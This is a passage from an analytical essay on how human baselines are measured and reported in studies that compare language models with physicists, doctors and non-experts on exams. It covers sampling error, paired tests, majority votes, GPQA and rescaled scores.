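DeepSeek's expert setting missed two questions in Chinese. This would be remarkable if well-prepared candidates typically score 75%, but less so if they score 97%. It is also unclear whether a working technologist would score higher than GPT-5.4's 66%. GPT-5.4 scored only 34% on quality assurance questions, but some of these may depend on Chinese standards that a foreign professional wouldn't know either.

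Human scores would also help to explain why DeepSeek's expert setting scored 23 points lower on the translated questions. The translation may have damaged some questions, even though a senior physicist reviewed it, or DeepSeek may have learned the Chinese wording, since the book was on sale with its answers before the test. If technologists fluent in both languages took both versions, a 20-point drop would make the translation the likely cause, while a two-point drop would suggest a cause in the model. Zhu and colleagues say that they can't determine from their data what the models were trained on.

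Studies commonly compare models only with each other, even on exams that many people take. Segura, Perkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology Physics Education*, gave six models the 140 questions of the 2024 RAPHEX therapy exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 120 right and GPT-4o 112, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66 each. Their published abstract gives no score for the trainees who use the exam to prepare. The ranking may be all a student needs to choose which of the six models to study with, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with a physicist.

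### Where some older human figures come from

Measured and assumed scores also appear together for MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, three older question sets that researchers have used to test many medical models. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and Winther, 2022) lists human scores for all three.

PubMedQA's human score of 78% was measured on one person, who read research abstracts with the conclusions removed and decided whether the answer to each question was yes, no or maybe. The 60% for MedQA was assumed from the approximate pass mark of the American medical licensing exam.

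The 90% for MedMCQA comes from the marks of top candidates in India's entrance exams for specialist training. These candidates were among the best of a very large field, and they took the real exams rather than the researchers' collection of questions. Anyone who reads the three figures as "human performance" is comparing a model with one annotator, a rule and a group of top candidates.

### What reports leave out

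Even a measured score is hard to interpret without knowing how people took the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in 101 reports that introduced benchmarks (public test sets for models) of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 28 didn't state how many people took part. One report mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

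Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. They cut each question down to two options. Some people saw the image for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, while others looked for as long as they liked. Some read the question before seeing the image and others only afterwards.

People who had only a glimpse before reading the question averaged 66.9%. Those who knew the question and could take their time averaged 81.0%, and on one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first group, but only six beat the second. Whether the other seven score better or worse than people therefore depends on how the researcher chooses to test the people.

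The published human score on a benchmark about small details in large pictures was 98.95%, while people in the new study scored 60.6% at best. Kang and colleagues don't think the published score is wrong. The people tested for it may have been able to zoom in, which those in the new study could not do, but the report doesn't describe the conditions well enough to tell.

Physicists see exam questions for much longer than 80 milliseconds, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to written exams. But time limits and access to notes or calculators could have similar effects, and researchers can easily report these conditions.

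McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a good report should contain. They wrote the standard for AI companies that test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any question set. A report should give:

- the number of people who took the test, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
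- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how much time they had and how much they used, what resources they could consult, and what motivated them to try hard

Holmes and colleagues document the 2023 physics exam fairly well, giving the number of test-takers, their qualifications, the time limit and the rule on calculators. The residents' scores in the Turkish study are harder to interpret because the time limit is missing. The neurology scores are also harder to interpret, because the users' qualifications are missing.

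STREAM doesn't require a human baseline, but researchers without one should explain why, give another point of comparison, and say how they arrived at it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which scores would be worrying, which is close to what an Angoff panel does. A pass mark set by physicists for the 150 board-style questions would probably qualify, but a range of 70% to 75% with no source would not.

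Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three companies' reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and perhaps level with them on the other three.

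Human scores added afterwards may come from a different question format than the model's. On one of the six, a test of practical virology, the experts had to identify every correct statement in a list, while Gemini only had to choose one answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in the experts' format and 59% in an early version of Gemini's, so a 15-point gap between Gemini and the experts could come largely from the format.

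## Does the physicists' score describe one expert, the average expert or a group?

The nine physicists in the 2023 study averaged about 68%, and their group vote scored 91%. GPT-4 scored 76%, above their average but well below their group vote. Both human figures come from the same nine answer sheets, and both are imprecise because nine physicists and 100 questions are small samples.

### Luck in the choice of questions

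The exam could have contained a different 100 questions on the same seven topics. Suppose a physicist would get 70% right on an endless supply of such questions. On any particular 100 of them, the score will be somewhat higher or lower, typically by

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

This is the standard error. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true value, so this physicist would usually score between 61% and 79%. In a real example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of the 100 questions on two precise treatment techniques in the Chinese exam for radiotherapy technologists. Their 95% interval for its true score is 64.6% to 81.6%.

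Scores on smaller sets of questions are much less precise. On the 17 calculation questions in the physics exam, the standard error for a single test-taker scoring 70% is about 11 points, and on the 10 questions about radiation measurements it is more than 14. The lead that Holmes and colleagues report for GPT-4 "in nearly all subcategories" is therefore weak evidence about any one topic.

Averaging over nine physicists removes some of this luck, but how much depends on how often they get the same questions right. If all nine knew the same answers, the standard error would stay at about 4.6 points, the same as for one person. If their right answers were unrelated, it would fall to a third of that, about 1.5 points. Real physicists are somewhere in between, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone.

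### Luck in the choice of people

Dividing the spread between people (the standard deviation) by the square root of their number, which is three for nine people, gives an estimate of how much the average depends on who took the exam. Holmes and colleagues show the physicists' spread only in a chart, so the two values here are illustrative.

If the physicists' scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average would be 4 points. With only nine people, the spread is uncertain, so the 95% interval would be a little wider than usual, about 9 points either way. The average for physicists like these could then be anywhere from 59% to 77%, which includes GPT-4's 76%. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the interval would be about 63% to 73%, and GPT-4 would be clearly ahead.

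Small samples like this are common. McCaslin and colleagues warn that they produce noisy baselines, and recommend calculating beforehand how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a given difference (a power calculation). If the physicists' scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, researchers would need about 18 physicists for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point lead, and about 125 for a three-point lead, which is more than most hospitals could recruit.

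Another method is to keep recruiting until the average stops changing. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether chatbots playing a character answer consistently, used interviews with people as its baseline. It recruited them in five waves, reaching totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63, and stopped when the figures had settled. It found participants through earlier participants, and the sample skewed toward Koreans. A larger sample recruited this way gives a steadier average, but the people in it may still be unrepresentative.

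The physics exam has a similar problem, since Holmes and colleagues don't explain how they found their volunteers. In the preprint's acknowledgments, they thank two co-authors, Yuzhen Ding and Lian Zhang, for taking the exam. The journal version credits both with advising on the concept and experimental design. It credits other people with writing and editing the questions, so there is no sign that Ding or Zhang knew the answers in advance. But people who work with the researchers may differ from other physicists, and dividing by three doesn't correct for that.

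The mix of seniority could matter more. Suppose the four board-certified physicists averaged 78%, the three residents 65% and the two research fellows 52%. These invented figures give an overall average of 68%, the same as the real one. GPT-4 would then have beaten the average test-taker but scored below the average certified physicist. A group of six certified physicists and three residents with the same abilities would have averaged about 74%.

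In the Turkish radiology study, third-year residents scored 17 points higher than first-years, but seniority doesn't always make such a difference. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found similar performance among residents, fellows and fully trained doctors who diagnosed written cases on an online platform. Holmes and colleagues don't give separate averages for the certified physicists, residents and fellows, so we can't tell from the 68% how a certified physicist would do.

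### Comparing answers question by question

Since GPT-4 and the physicists answered the same questions, we can compare their scores more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. If an exam happens to contain many hard questions, everyone's score falls, but the difference between two scores may barely change.

A comparison between one GPT-4 attempt that scored 76 and one physicist who scored 68 depends only on the questions that one of them got right and the other got wrong. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of those questions were equally likely to favor either one.

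The eight-point difference could arise in several ways:

| Only GPT-4 right | Only the physicist right | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 24 questions | 16 questions | 27% |
| 14 questions | 6 questions | 12% |
| 10 questions | 2 questions | 4% |

The 24–16 split is roughly what we would expect if the two test-takers' correct answers were unrelated. The more often they miss the same questions, the stronger the same eight-point lead is as evidence of a difference between them.

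Models and people seem to find many of the same questions hard. *The PERFORM Study* compared three language models with residents on cases in obstetrics and gynecology, and the models' and residents' error patterns had a correlation of 0.67 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The models averaged 73.75% and the residents 65.35%, a gap similar to the one on the physics exam. A paired comparison should therefore be more precise than comparing separate averages, though the overlap differs between exams.

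Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare DeepSeek's fast setting, which scored 98.4%, with its expert setting, which scored 99.8%. The figures they report imply that only one of the two settings was right on 19 of the 1,053 questions. The expert setting was right on 17 of these and the fast setting on two. If the settings were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about seven times in 10,000, so the expert setting was almost certainly better on questions like these, despite a lead of only 15 questions.

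Holmes and colleagues published every test-taker's marks as a grid of shaded squares, one per question, but compared only averages and patterns of agreement. Someone could use the grid for a paired comparison between GPT-4 and each physicist, but a claim about physicists in general would still have to allow for the sample of only nine. One unusually strong or weak physicist affects 100 of the 900 human answers, so those answers are not 900 independent pieces of evidence.

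### How the group vote works

Holmes and colleagues combined the physicists' answers by taking the most common answer to each question, and did the same for the non-experts and for each model's repeated attempts. They broke ties at random.

| Group | Gain from voting |
|---|---|
| Nine medical physicists | 23 points |
| Bard, five attempts | 4 points |
| Six non-experts | 3 points |
| GPT-4, five attempts | 1 point |
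| GPT-3.5, five attempts | 1 point |

A conference poster by Wang and colleagues reports that the physicists' vote scored 91% overall and 94% on the calculation questions. Subtracting the 23-point gain from 91% puts their average at 68%, within a point for rounding. This average is an inference, but it matches the figure from Grandinetti and McBeth, which confirms that the "23%" in the 2023 paper means percentage points. A relative gain of 23% would put the average at 74%.

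Voting can turn nine mediocre scores into one good one because a majority can be right even when several members are wrong. Suppose that each physicist has a 68% chance of getting any question right and that their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least five of the nine are right is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.68ᵏ × 0.32⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.87.

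Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k physicists are right. With an individual score of 69%, the result would be 89%, so the exact average makes little difference to it.

The physicists' vote scored higher than 87%, even though real people's mistakes are not fully independent. This is possible because the right answer doesn't need five votes. If four physicists choose it and the other five split between the wrong options three to two, the right answer wins. How much this helps depends on whether the people who are wrong choose the same wrong option:

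| Chance that each physicist is right | Vote is right if mistakes are spread evenly over three options | Vote is right if all mistakes fall on one option |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | over 99% | 99% |
| 68% | 97% | 87% |
| 50% | 79% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 27% |
| 25% | 25% | 5% |

When only 40% of physicists answer a question correctly, the group's vote is still right more often than not if the wrong answers are spread across the other options. If a common misconception leads many of them to the same wrong answer, the group does worse than a single member. When people are guessing and only 25% are right, voting doesn't help, which is consistent with the small gains of the non-experts and Bard.

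The table also shows why an average score isn't enough to predict how a group vote would score. Suppose the physicists' 68% came from 50 questions that 96% of physicists get right and 50 that only 40% get right. The vote would score about 80% if the mistakes were scattered across the wrong options. If everyone who missed a hard question chose the same wrong option, the vote would score about 63%, which is below the physicists' average.

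The physicists' actual vote scored 91%, closer to the 97% expected if the questions were equally hard and the mistakes were scattered. On most questions that an individual physicist missed, enough of the others must have known the answer, or chosen different wrong answers, for the vote to be correct.

Holmes and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in knowledge among the physicists, which is very likely right. They add that the physicists "knew when to guess" and how to guess intelligently. The data can't show this, because nobody asked the physicists how sure they were. The paper measures "confidence" by counting how many of a group's members, or of a model's attempts, got the same question right. This measures agreement between different people for the physicists, but agreement between repeated attempts for a model.

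The physicists took the exam separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterward in a vote to approximate the group's performance. In their 2026 review, Ding and colleagues write that "a collaborative team of medical physicists" outperformed GPT-4. They take this as evidence that collective expertise matters, particularly for ambiguous questions and safety-critical judgment. But the vote didn't test collaboration or judgment about safety. A real discussion might have beaten 91%, since one physicist who remembers the protocol can convince eight who don't. It might also have done worse if the most senior person was wrong and everyone else deferred.

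### Why voting did not help GPT-4

GPT-4 answered 67 of the 100 questions correctly in all five attempts and 14 incorrectly in all five. Voting across the attempts could therefore change the result only on the other 19. GPT-4 got about nine of those right in an average attempt, and voting raised that to about ten. Even if voting had given the right answer to all 19, the score would have been 86%, still below the physicists' 91%.

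If five independent test-takers each had a 76% chance of answering any question correctly, matching GPT-4's average, all five would be right on about 25 questions (a 0.76⁵ chance on each) and all five would be wrong on almost none. Their majority vote would score about 91%, as high as the nine physicists' majority vote. GPT-4's average was high enough for voting to help a great deal, but its attempts were too alike.

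Because GPT-4 mostly gives the same answers each time, repeating the test makes its score only slightly more precise. A single attempt scoring 76% has a standard error of about 4.3 points from the choice of questions, and averaging five attempts reduces it only to about 3.8 points. The five attempts do show that the score doesn't depend much on how the researchers phrased the instructions, which they changed each time.

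GPT-3.5 was less consistent, with 35 questions right in every attempt and 28 wrong in every attempt. That left more questions, 37, on which voting could help, but voting raised the score by only one point because GPT-3.5 answered those questions correctly only about half the time.

Repeated attempts were even less like different people in the follow-up study by Wang and colleagues, who set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0.1 for every model except o1-preview, where users couldn't change it. Most of the variation between attempts then comes from shuffling the answer options. A small spread between five such attempts means that the model scores consistently on those questions, but it doesn't show how a different model, or the same model on different questions, would score.

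### Is one model tested five times comparable to nine people?

A physicist who took the exam five times might also keep making the same mistakes. Holmes and colleagues raise this objection and concede that the comparison may not be completely fair, but they call the point "arguably irrelevant" because there are many experienced physicists and only a few models as capable as GPT-4.

Feinberg, Raymond and Haist (2015), in *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams*, studied candidates who retook a certification exam after failing it. When candidates missed the same question both times, they chose the same wrong option 68% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time.

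Babcock and Siegel (2022), in *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance*, found much the same among people who had passed a medical imaging exam, given up their certificate and later returned to regain it. They compared 683 returning candidates, whose median gap was 9.8 years, with 4,737 ordinary repeat candidates.

| Result on the repeated question | Ordinary repeat candidates | Returning candidates |
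|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| Right, then wrong | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| Wrong, then right | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Wrong both times | 22.2% | 9.5% |
| Same wrong option, among those wrong both times | 67.8% | 65.7% |

Babcock and Siegel conclude that professional misconceptions can last for years. In a simple model where some people hold a fixed wrong belief and everyone else guesses evenly among the wrong options, fixed beliefs cause about half of the returning candidates' repeated mistakes. The true share may be lower, because guessers often find one wrong option more plausible than the others.

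So people do repeat their mistakes, but they seem less consistent than GPT-4. In both groups in the table, about 73% of answers stayed right or stayed wrong. In *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items*, about 15% of repeated questions went from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong, so a similar share, 74%, stayed the same. GPT-4's results over five attempts imply that roughly 90% of its answers would stay right or stay wrong across two attempts.

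This comparison exaggerates the difference between people and the model. The candidates had months or years to study or forget between attempts, while GPT-4 did not change comparably. A physicist who retook the exam the next morning would probably repeat far more than 73% of the results. Nobody has run that experiment with the nine physicists, so it is unclear how much one physicist would gain from a vote among their own attempts. The gain would probably be much less than 23 points, because a colleague mostly adds knowledge that the first physicist doesn't have.

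The 23-point gain comes from asking different people and the one-point gain from asking the same model again, so the difference doesn't show that physicists reason more flexibly than GPT-4. Holmes and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's consistency may be a sign of memorization, but a test-taker who reasons carefully from the same wrong belief will also be consistent.

Their reply was sensible as practical advice in 2023. A hospital that doubted an answer could ask another physicist for something close to a second opinion, whereas asking GPT-4 again mostly produced the same answer. The claim that there were few comparable models soon went out of date. By September 2024, Wang and colleagues could choose among five models that averaged at least 80% on the same exam.

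### Votes among different models, and among models and doctors

The natural comparison for a group of nine physicists is a group of different models that vote on each answer. Wang and colleagues had the data to calculate such a vote but report each model's score separately. There were only seven questions that all five models got wrong at least once. On each of the other 93, at least one model was right in every attempt. A vote could still get some of those 93 wrong, because four models that share a mistake would outvote one correct model.

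Zöller and colleagues pooled the answers of five different models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written medical cases that physicians had diagnosed on the online platform. Each model ranked up to five diagnoses per case. The researchers matched different names for the same disease, then added up scores that gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate models. The combined list included the right diagnosis more often than any single model's list, but ranked it first only about as often as the best model did.

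Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, while groups of five missed it in 22%. Some of that improvement comes from the longer list, since a physician may offer only one diagnosis and a group can offer five. Still, the 27-point gain is similar to the physicists' gain from voting.

The researchers also found that models agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. When the group missed it, a model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

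A weaker partner can help if they make different mistakes, which explains why adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. In most comparisons, replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models also helped. The strongest group contained both physicians and models. These results come from cases chosen partly for their educational value and from models that are now old, so the gains may differ in size on physics exams or with newer models.

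Newer models still share many failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine recent models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. On 42.1% of the decisions, none of the nine was fully right, so no vote among their answers could have picked a fully right one. If nine models were each right only 30% of the time and made mistakes independently, all nine would miss about 4% of questions.

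Some of these shared failures may have other causes. In 419 of the decisions, the right answer was whatever the treating doctors had done in a published case, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. All nine models could reasonably recommend the standard treatment and be marked wrong. On the 1,586 decisions based on published guidelines, the share that every model missed was lower but still 35.7%.

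Agreement between two models can also look more impressive than it is. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's expert setting gave the same answer to 694 questions, and all 694 answers were right. But DeepSeek's expert setting missed only two of the 1,053 questions, so its answers were almost always right whether or not GPT-5.4 agreed.

People can lose their independence too. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, some of them with help from an AI system. Those who had help during training became more accurate individually, even when they later worked without it. However, they shared more mistakes than novices who had help only while making their diagnoses, which reduced the benefit of combining their judgments. In a second experiment, help during an early round of diagnoses led to fewer shared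 mistakes in a later round without it, so the effect depends on when people get help.

The same could happen to physicists who learn from language models. Their average score on a future exam might rise, while voting might add less than 23 points to it. Voting might also add less for physicists who all trained at one hospital, since they may have learned the same local habits.

People and AI systems can correct each other only if they answer separately before anyone combines the answers. *Human–AI collectives* suggests a way to do this with little human effort, called a hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI answer independently, and a second person answers only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this approach with showing people the AI's advice and argues that independent answers make the combination more accurate.

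### Which human score to use

A researcher who has nine answer sheets can report several different human scores, and each is the right one for some purpose.

| Human score | What it can be used to judge |
|---|---|
| Average of all nine | Whether the model beats a typical member of this mixed group |
| Average of the board-certified physicists | Whether the model knows as much as a fully qualified physicist |
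| Share of people the model beats | How unusual the model's score would be for a physicist |
| Best individual | Whether anyone in the group did better than the model |
| Group vote | How much the nine know between them |

The board-certified physicists' average is the most relevant to claims about expert knowledge, but it comes from only four people. Its standard error is half the standard deviation of the scores, compared with a third for all nine physicists, so it is a noisier estimate. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting more certified physicists and reporting trainees separately.

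The share of people a model outscores is easier to understand than a difference in average scores. Zöller and colleagues report that their five combined models did strictly better than 85% of physicians on the cases each physician had solved. With only nine physicists, this share would be much less precise.

The best individual score rises with the number of people tested, so it doesn't show the limit of human ability. If nine physicists each had a 68% chance of getting any question right, the top score would average about 75% through luck alone, and the top score among a hundred such physicists would be higher. To find out whether the top scorer is really better than the others, researchers would have to test that person again on new questions.

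The group vote is hard to beat, and comparisons with it can be just as noisy. o1-preview beat the physicists' vote by only three questions. Even if those were the only questions on which one was right and the other wrong, a three-to-none split in either direction would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to be the one that was right. On the calculation questions, the vote missed one of 17, and GPT-4o's score of 96% puts it about a third of a question ahead.

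The choice of human score can also change the conclusion. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* compared a model with human readers at picking out the main diagnosis from radiology reports of bones and joints. The model was right in 95.7% of cases and individual readers in 86.5%, a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers combined the readers' answers into a consensus, it was right as often as the model. Across the 23 cases, each was right on one that the other missed. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the model and the consensus.

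Both comparisons are valid, but they suit different situations. If one person normally reads a report alone, the individual score shows the hospital's current performance. If several people read every report and agree on an answer, the consensus is the better comparison. For a physics question that a hospital would normally give to whichever physicist is on duty, the 91% is too high a standard and an average is more realistic, preferably of certified physicists.

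## What does the non-experts' score show?

The six engineers and computer scientists in the 2023 study scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. Their result is more useful for judging the questions than for judging GPT-4.

People can often answer a multiple-choice question without knowing the subject. They may remember something from school, rule out options that look absurd, or notice that the correct option is longer and more carefully worded than the others. The six non-experts had advanced degrees, so they had presumably taken many exams and knew these tricks, and they could also do the arithmetic. If general knowledge and these tricks were enough to answer most of the questions, the non-experts would have scored well above 25%.

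A well-educated group shows the effect of training in the subject better than a random sample of adults would. Physicists know more mathematics than most adults and are more used to exams, and either difference could explain a gap between physicists and the public. Engineers resemble physicists in both respects, so most of the roughly 43-point gap between them on this exam probably comes from training in the subject.

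### A few easy questions could go unnoticed

A score near chance doesn't mean that every question requires specialist knowledge. An engineer should know that an electric field can't accelerate a neutron, and a computer scientist should be able to work out how long it takes to send a CT scan. Suppose someone knows the answers to k of the 100 questions and guesses the rest. Their expected score is about

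k + 0.25 × (100 − k) = 25 + 0.75k.

Someone who knows five answers can therefore expect to score about 29. The average score of six people who only guess will usually be within about 3.5 points of 25, so a group whose members each knew four or five answers would score much like a group that knew none.

Six people are also too few to show which questions are easy. If all six guessed every answer, at least four of them would still be right on about four of the 100 questions. Researchers could test more non-experts, or ask them to mark the answers they are sure of.

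### Clues that help models but not people

Language models may also be able to use clues that people miss. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues tested this with the "Glianorex", an organ that a physician invented along with its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the physician's notes into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions about them.

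Two doctors who had not read the textbooks answered 100 of the questions. Each scored 27% and reported mostly guessing. Fourteen models, also without the textbooks, averaged 64%. Since nobody could have learned about the Glianorex beforehand, the models must have found many of the answers some other way. Griot and colleagues conclude that the models often relied on shallow cues and test-taking strategies. The doctors' scores alone would have suggested that the questions contained no useful clues.

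The effect is probably smaller on the physics exam. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and the models that answered them may phrase correct options in similar ways. A physicist wrote the 100 physics questions, and Bard scored only slightly above chance on them, so any clues weren't obvious to every model. Giving a model the answer options without the question would test this more directly. Griot and colleagues did this with one model, but Holmes and colleagues did not.

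### What the public knows and what an outsider could look up

Holmes and colleagues write that the non-experts' scores suggest "the general population knows very little about radiation oncology physics". This is very likely true, but the study is poor evidence for it. The six non-experts were not a sample of the public. None had any known experience of the subject, whereas the public includes radiation therapists, nurses and patients who have read about their own treatment.

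The exam is also too hard to measure small amounts of knowledge. Someone may know that doctors spread treatment over many sessions, or that staff leave the room before the beam goes on, and still score 25% if no question covers it.

The six non-experts worked without books or the web, so their score doesn't show what an able outsider could look up. An engineer who has never heard of TG-142 could probably find its limit on monthly output drift within minutes.

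An experiment by Grandinetti and McBeth gives some idea of how much looking things up can help, though they tested models rather than people. They collected about 60 documents, including AAPM reports and textbooks, and gave each model the passages that seemed most relevant to each RAPHEX question. Under their strict scoring rule, GPT-4's overall score rose from 66% to 81%. Its score rose from 36% to 82% on radiation safety, but only from 53% to 60% on calculations. Gemini Pro, a weaker model, improved from 31% to 40% overall.

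The documents evidently contained much of the information GPT-4 lacked, but a test-taker also had to understand the passages. It is hard to predict how well engineers would do that. Anyone who tries the experiment with the original 100 questions will also have to prevent participants from seeing the answer key, which is now online.

### GPQA and non-experts with web access

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of science questions designed so that people could not simply look up the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how it works. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, spending more than 30 minutes on each question on average. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field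 scored 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes they identified in retrospect.

By the formula above, people would score 34% if they knew or found the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest. The experts' score of 65% corresponds to knowing or finding 53% of the answers. So the non-experts could answer few of the questions even with half an hour on the web. GPQA's 34% is better evidence of difficulty than the engineers' 25% on the physics exam, because an engineer working without the web can score 25% even if most of the answers are on the first page of search results.

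Both human scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, slightly above the non-experts and far below the experts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

Evaluators now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In October 2026, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* was 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test has reached its ceiling, meaning that scores are so close to full marks that it no longer separates the models taking it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and the evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models for this reason (*GPQA Diamond*).

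The 65% and 34% are human scores on the full set, although Artificial Analysis presents them as scores on Diamond. Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so by design those experts score 100% on it and the non-experts score below 50%. Neither score would be a fair baseline, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions.

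OpenAI compares GPT-4 with another expert score, 70%. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent before people and models can be compared meaningfully. To compare a model with an expert score on GPQA, a reader has to know which questions and which experts the score refers to.

### Why beating non-experts is weak evidence of competence

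When non-experts score near chance, a model needs only a little knowledge to beat them. GPT-3.5 beat the engineers by almost 30 points on the physics exam and still got nearly half of the questions wrong. A hospital wouldn't ask an untrained engineer to check a treatment plan, so outscoring one is weak evidence that a model could do that work.

McCaslin and colleagues think expert baselines are typically the most useful, and they want reports to state each expert's field. The field matters because a chemist with a PhD is an expert on GPQA's chemistry questions but not on many of its physics questions. The six engineers are likewise experts in their own fields.

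The non-expert score is more useful alongside an expert one. The wide gap between the engineers' and physicists' averages makes a score between them easier to interpret. If the gap had been much narrower, with the engineers at 60% and the physicists at 68%, people could have earned most of the marks without any training in the subject, and GPT-4's 76% would be weak evidence of its knowledge of medical physics.

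### Rescaling a model's score

One way to use both baselines is to set the non-experts' score to 0 and the experts' to 1:

rescaled score = (model − non-experts) / (experts − non-experts).

Holmes and colleagues show the non-experts' average only in a chart, so this example uses the chance level of 25% instead. GPT-4 scored 76% and the physicists averaged 68%, so GPT-4's rescaled score is (76 − 25) / (68 − 25) = 51 / 43 ≈ 1.19.

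| Test-taker | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts (chance level) | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 0.67 |
| Medical physicists, average | 68% | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 1.51 |
| Medical physicists, group vote | 91% | 1.53 |
| o1-preview | 94% | 1.60 |
| Full marks | 100% | 1.74 |

Rescaling helps compare exams of different difficulty. On GPQA, GPT-4's 39% becomes (39 − 34) / (65 − 34) ≈ 0.16, so on this scale GPT-4 was much further below the experts than GPT-3.5 was on the physics exam. But GPQA's non-experts, unlike the engineers, could use the web. If zero is set at the chance level instead of the non-experts' score, GPT-4's rescaled GPQA score more than doubles, to 0.35.

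The result also depends on the accuracy of the experts' average. With a sample of nine, the true average for physicists like these could be 77%, which would lower GPT-4's 1.19 to 0.98. Replacing the 25% with 28% would only raise the 1.19 to 1.20.

A value between 0 and 1 means that a model scored between the non-experts' and the physicists' averages. It doesn't measure a share of a physicist's ability, since GPT-3.5, at 0.67, may know different things from a physicist who also scores 54%. Values above 1 are harder to interpret because there is no higher-scoring group to compare them with. o1-preview's 1.60 doesn't mean that it has 60% more expertise than a physicist, because the scale counts exam questions. The extra questions a model answers correctly after passing the physicists' average may require more skill, or only a better memory for protocols. For some of them, the answer key may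 be wrong and the model may give the same wrong answer.

Individual physicists can also score above 1, since 1 is their average. Their group vote scores 1.53, even though none of the nine learned anything from the others. Full marks give 1.74, so a model that knew far more than o1-preview could score at most 0.14 higher.

### Non-experts with a model's help

A non-expert baseline measures how well people do without a model. To find out how much a model would help them, researchers can randomly assign non-experts to work with or without it. The difference between the groups' scores depends on both how well the model answers the questions and how well people use it.

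Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), ran such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three groups could talk to a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

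The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than those people, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to roughly 45% of cases. All the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most of their choices were wrong.

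In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of its conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their final answer. The models also mentioned wrong conditions, and participants were not good at telling which suggestions were right.

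Neither exam questions nor simulated patients revealed this problem. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions from MedQA on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

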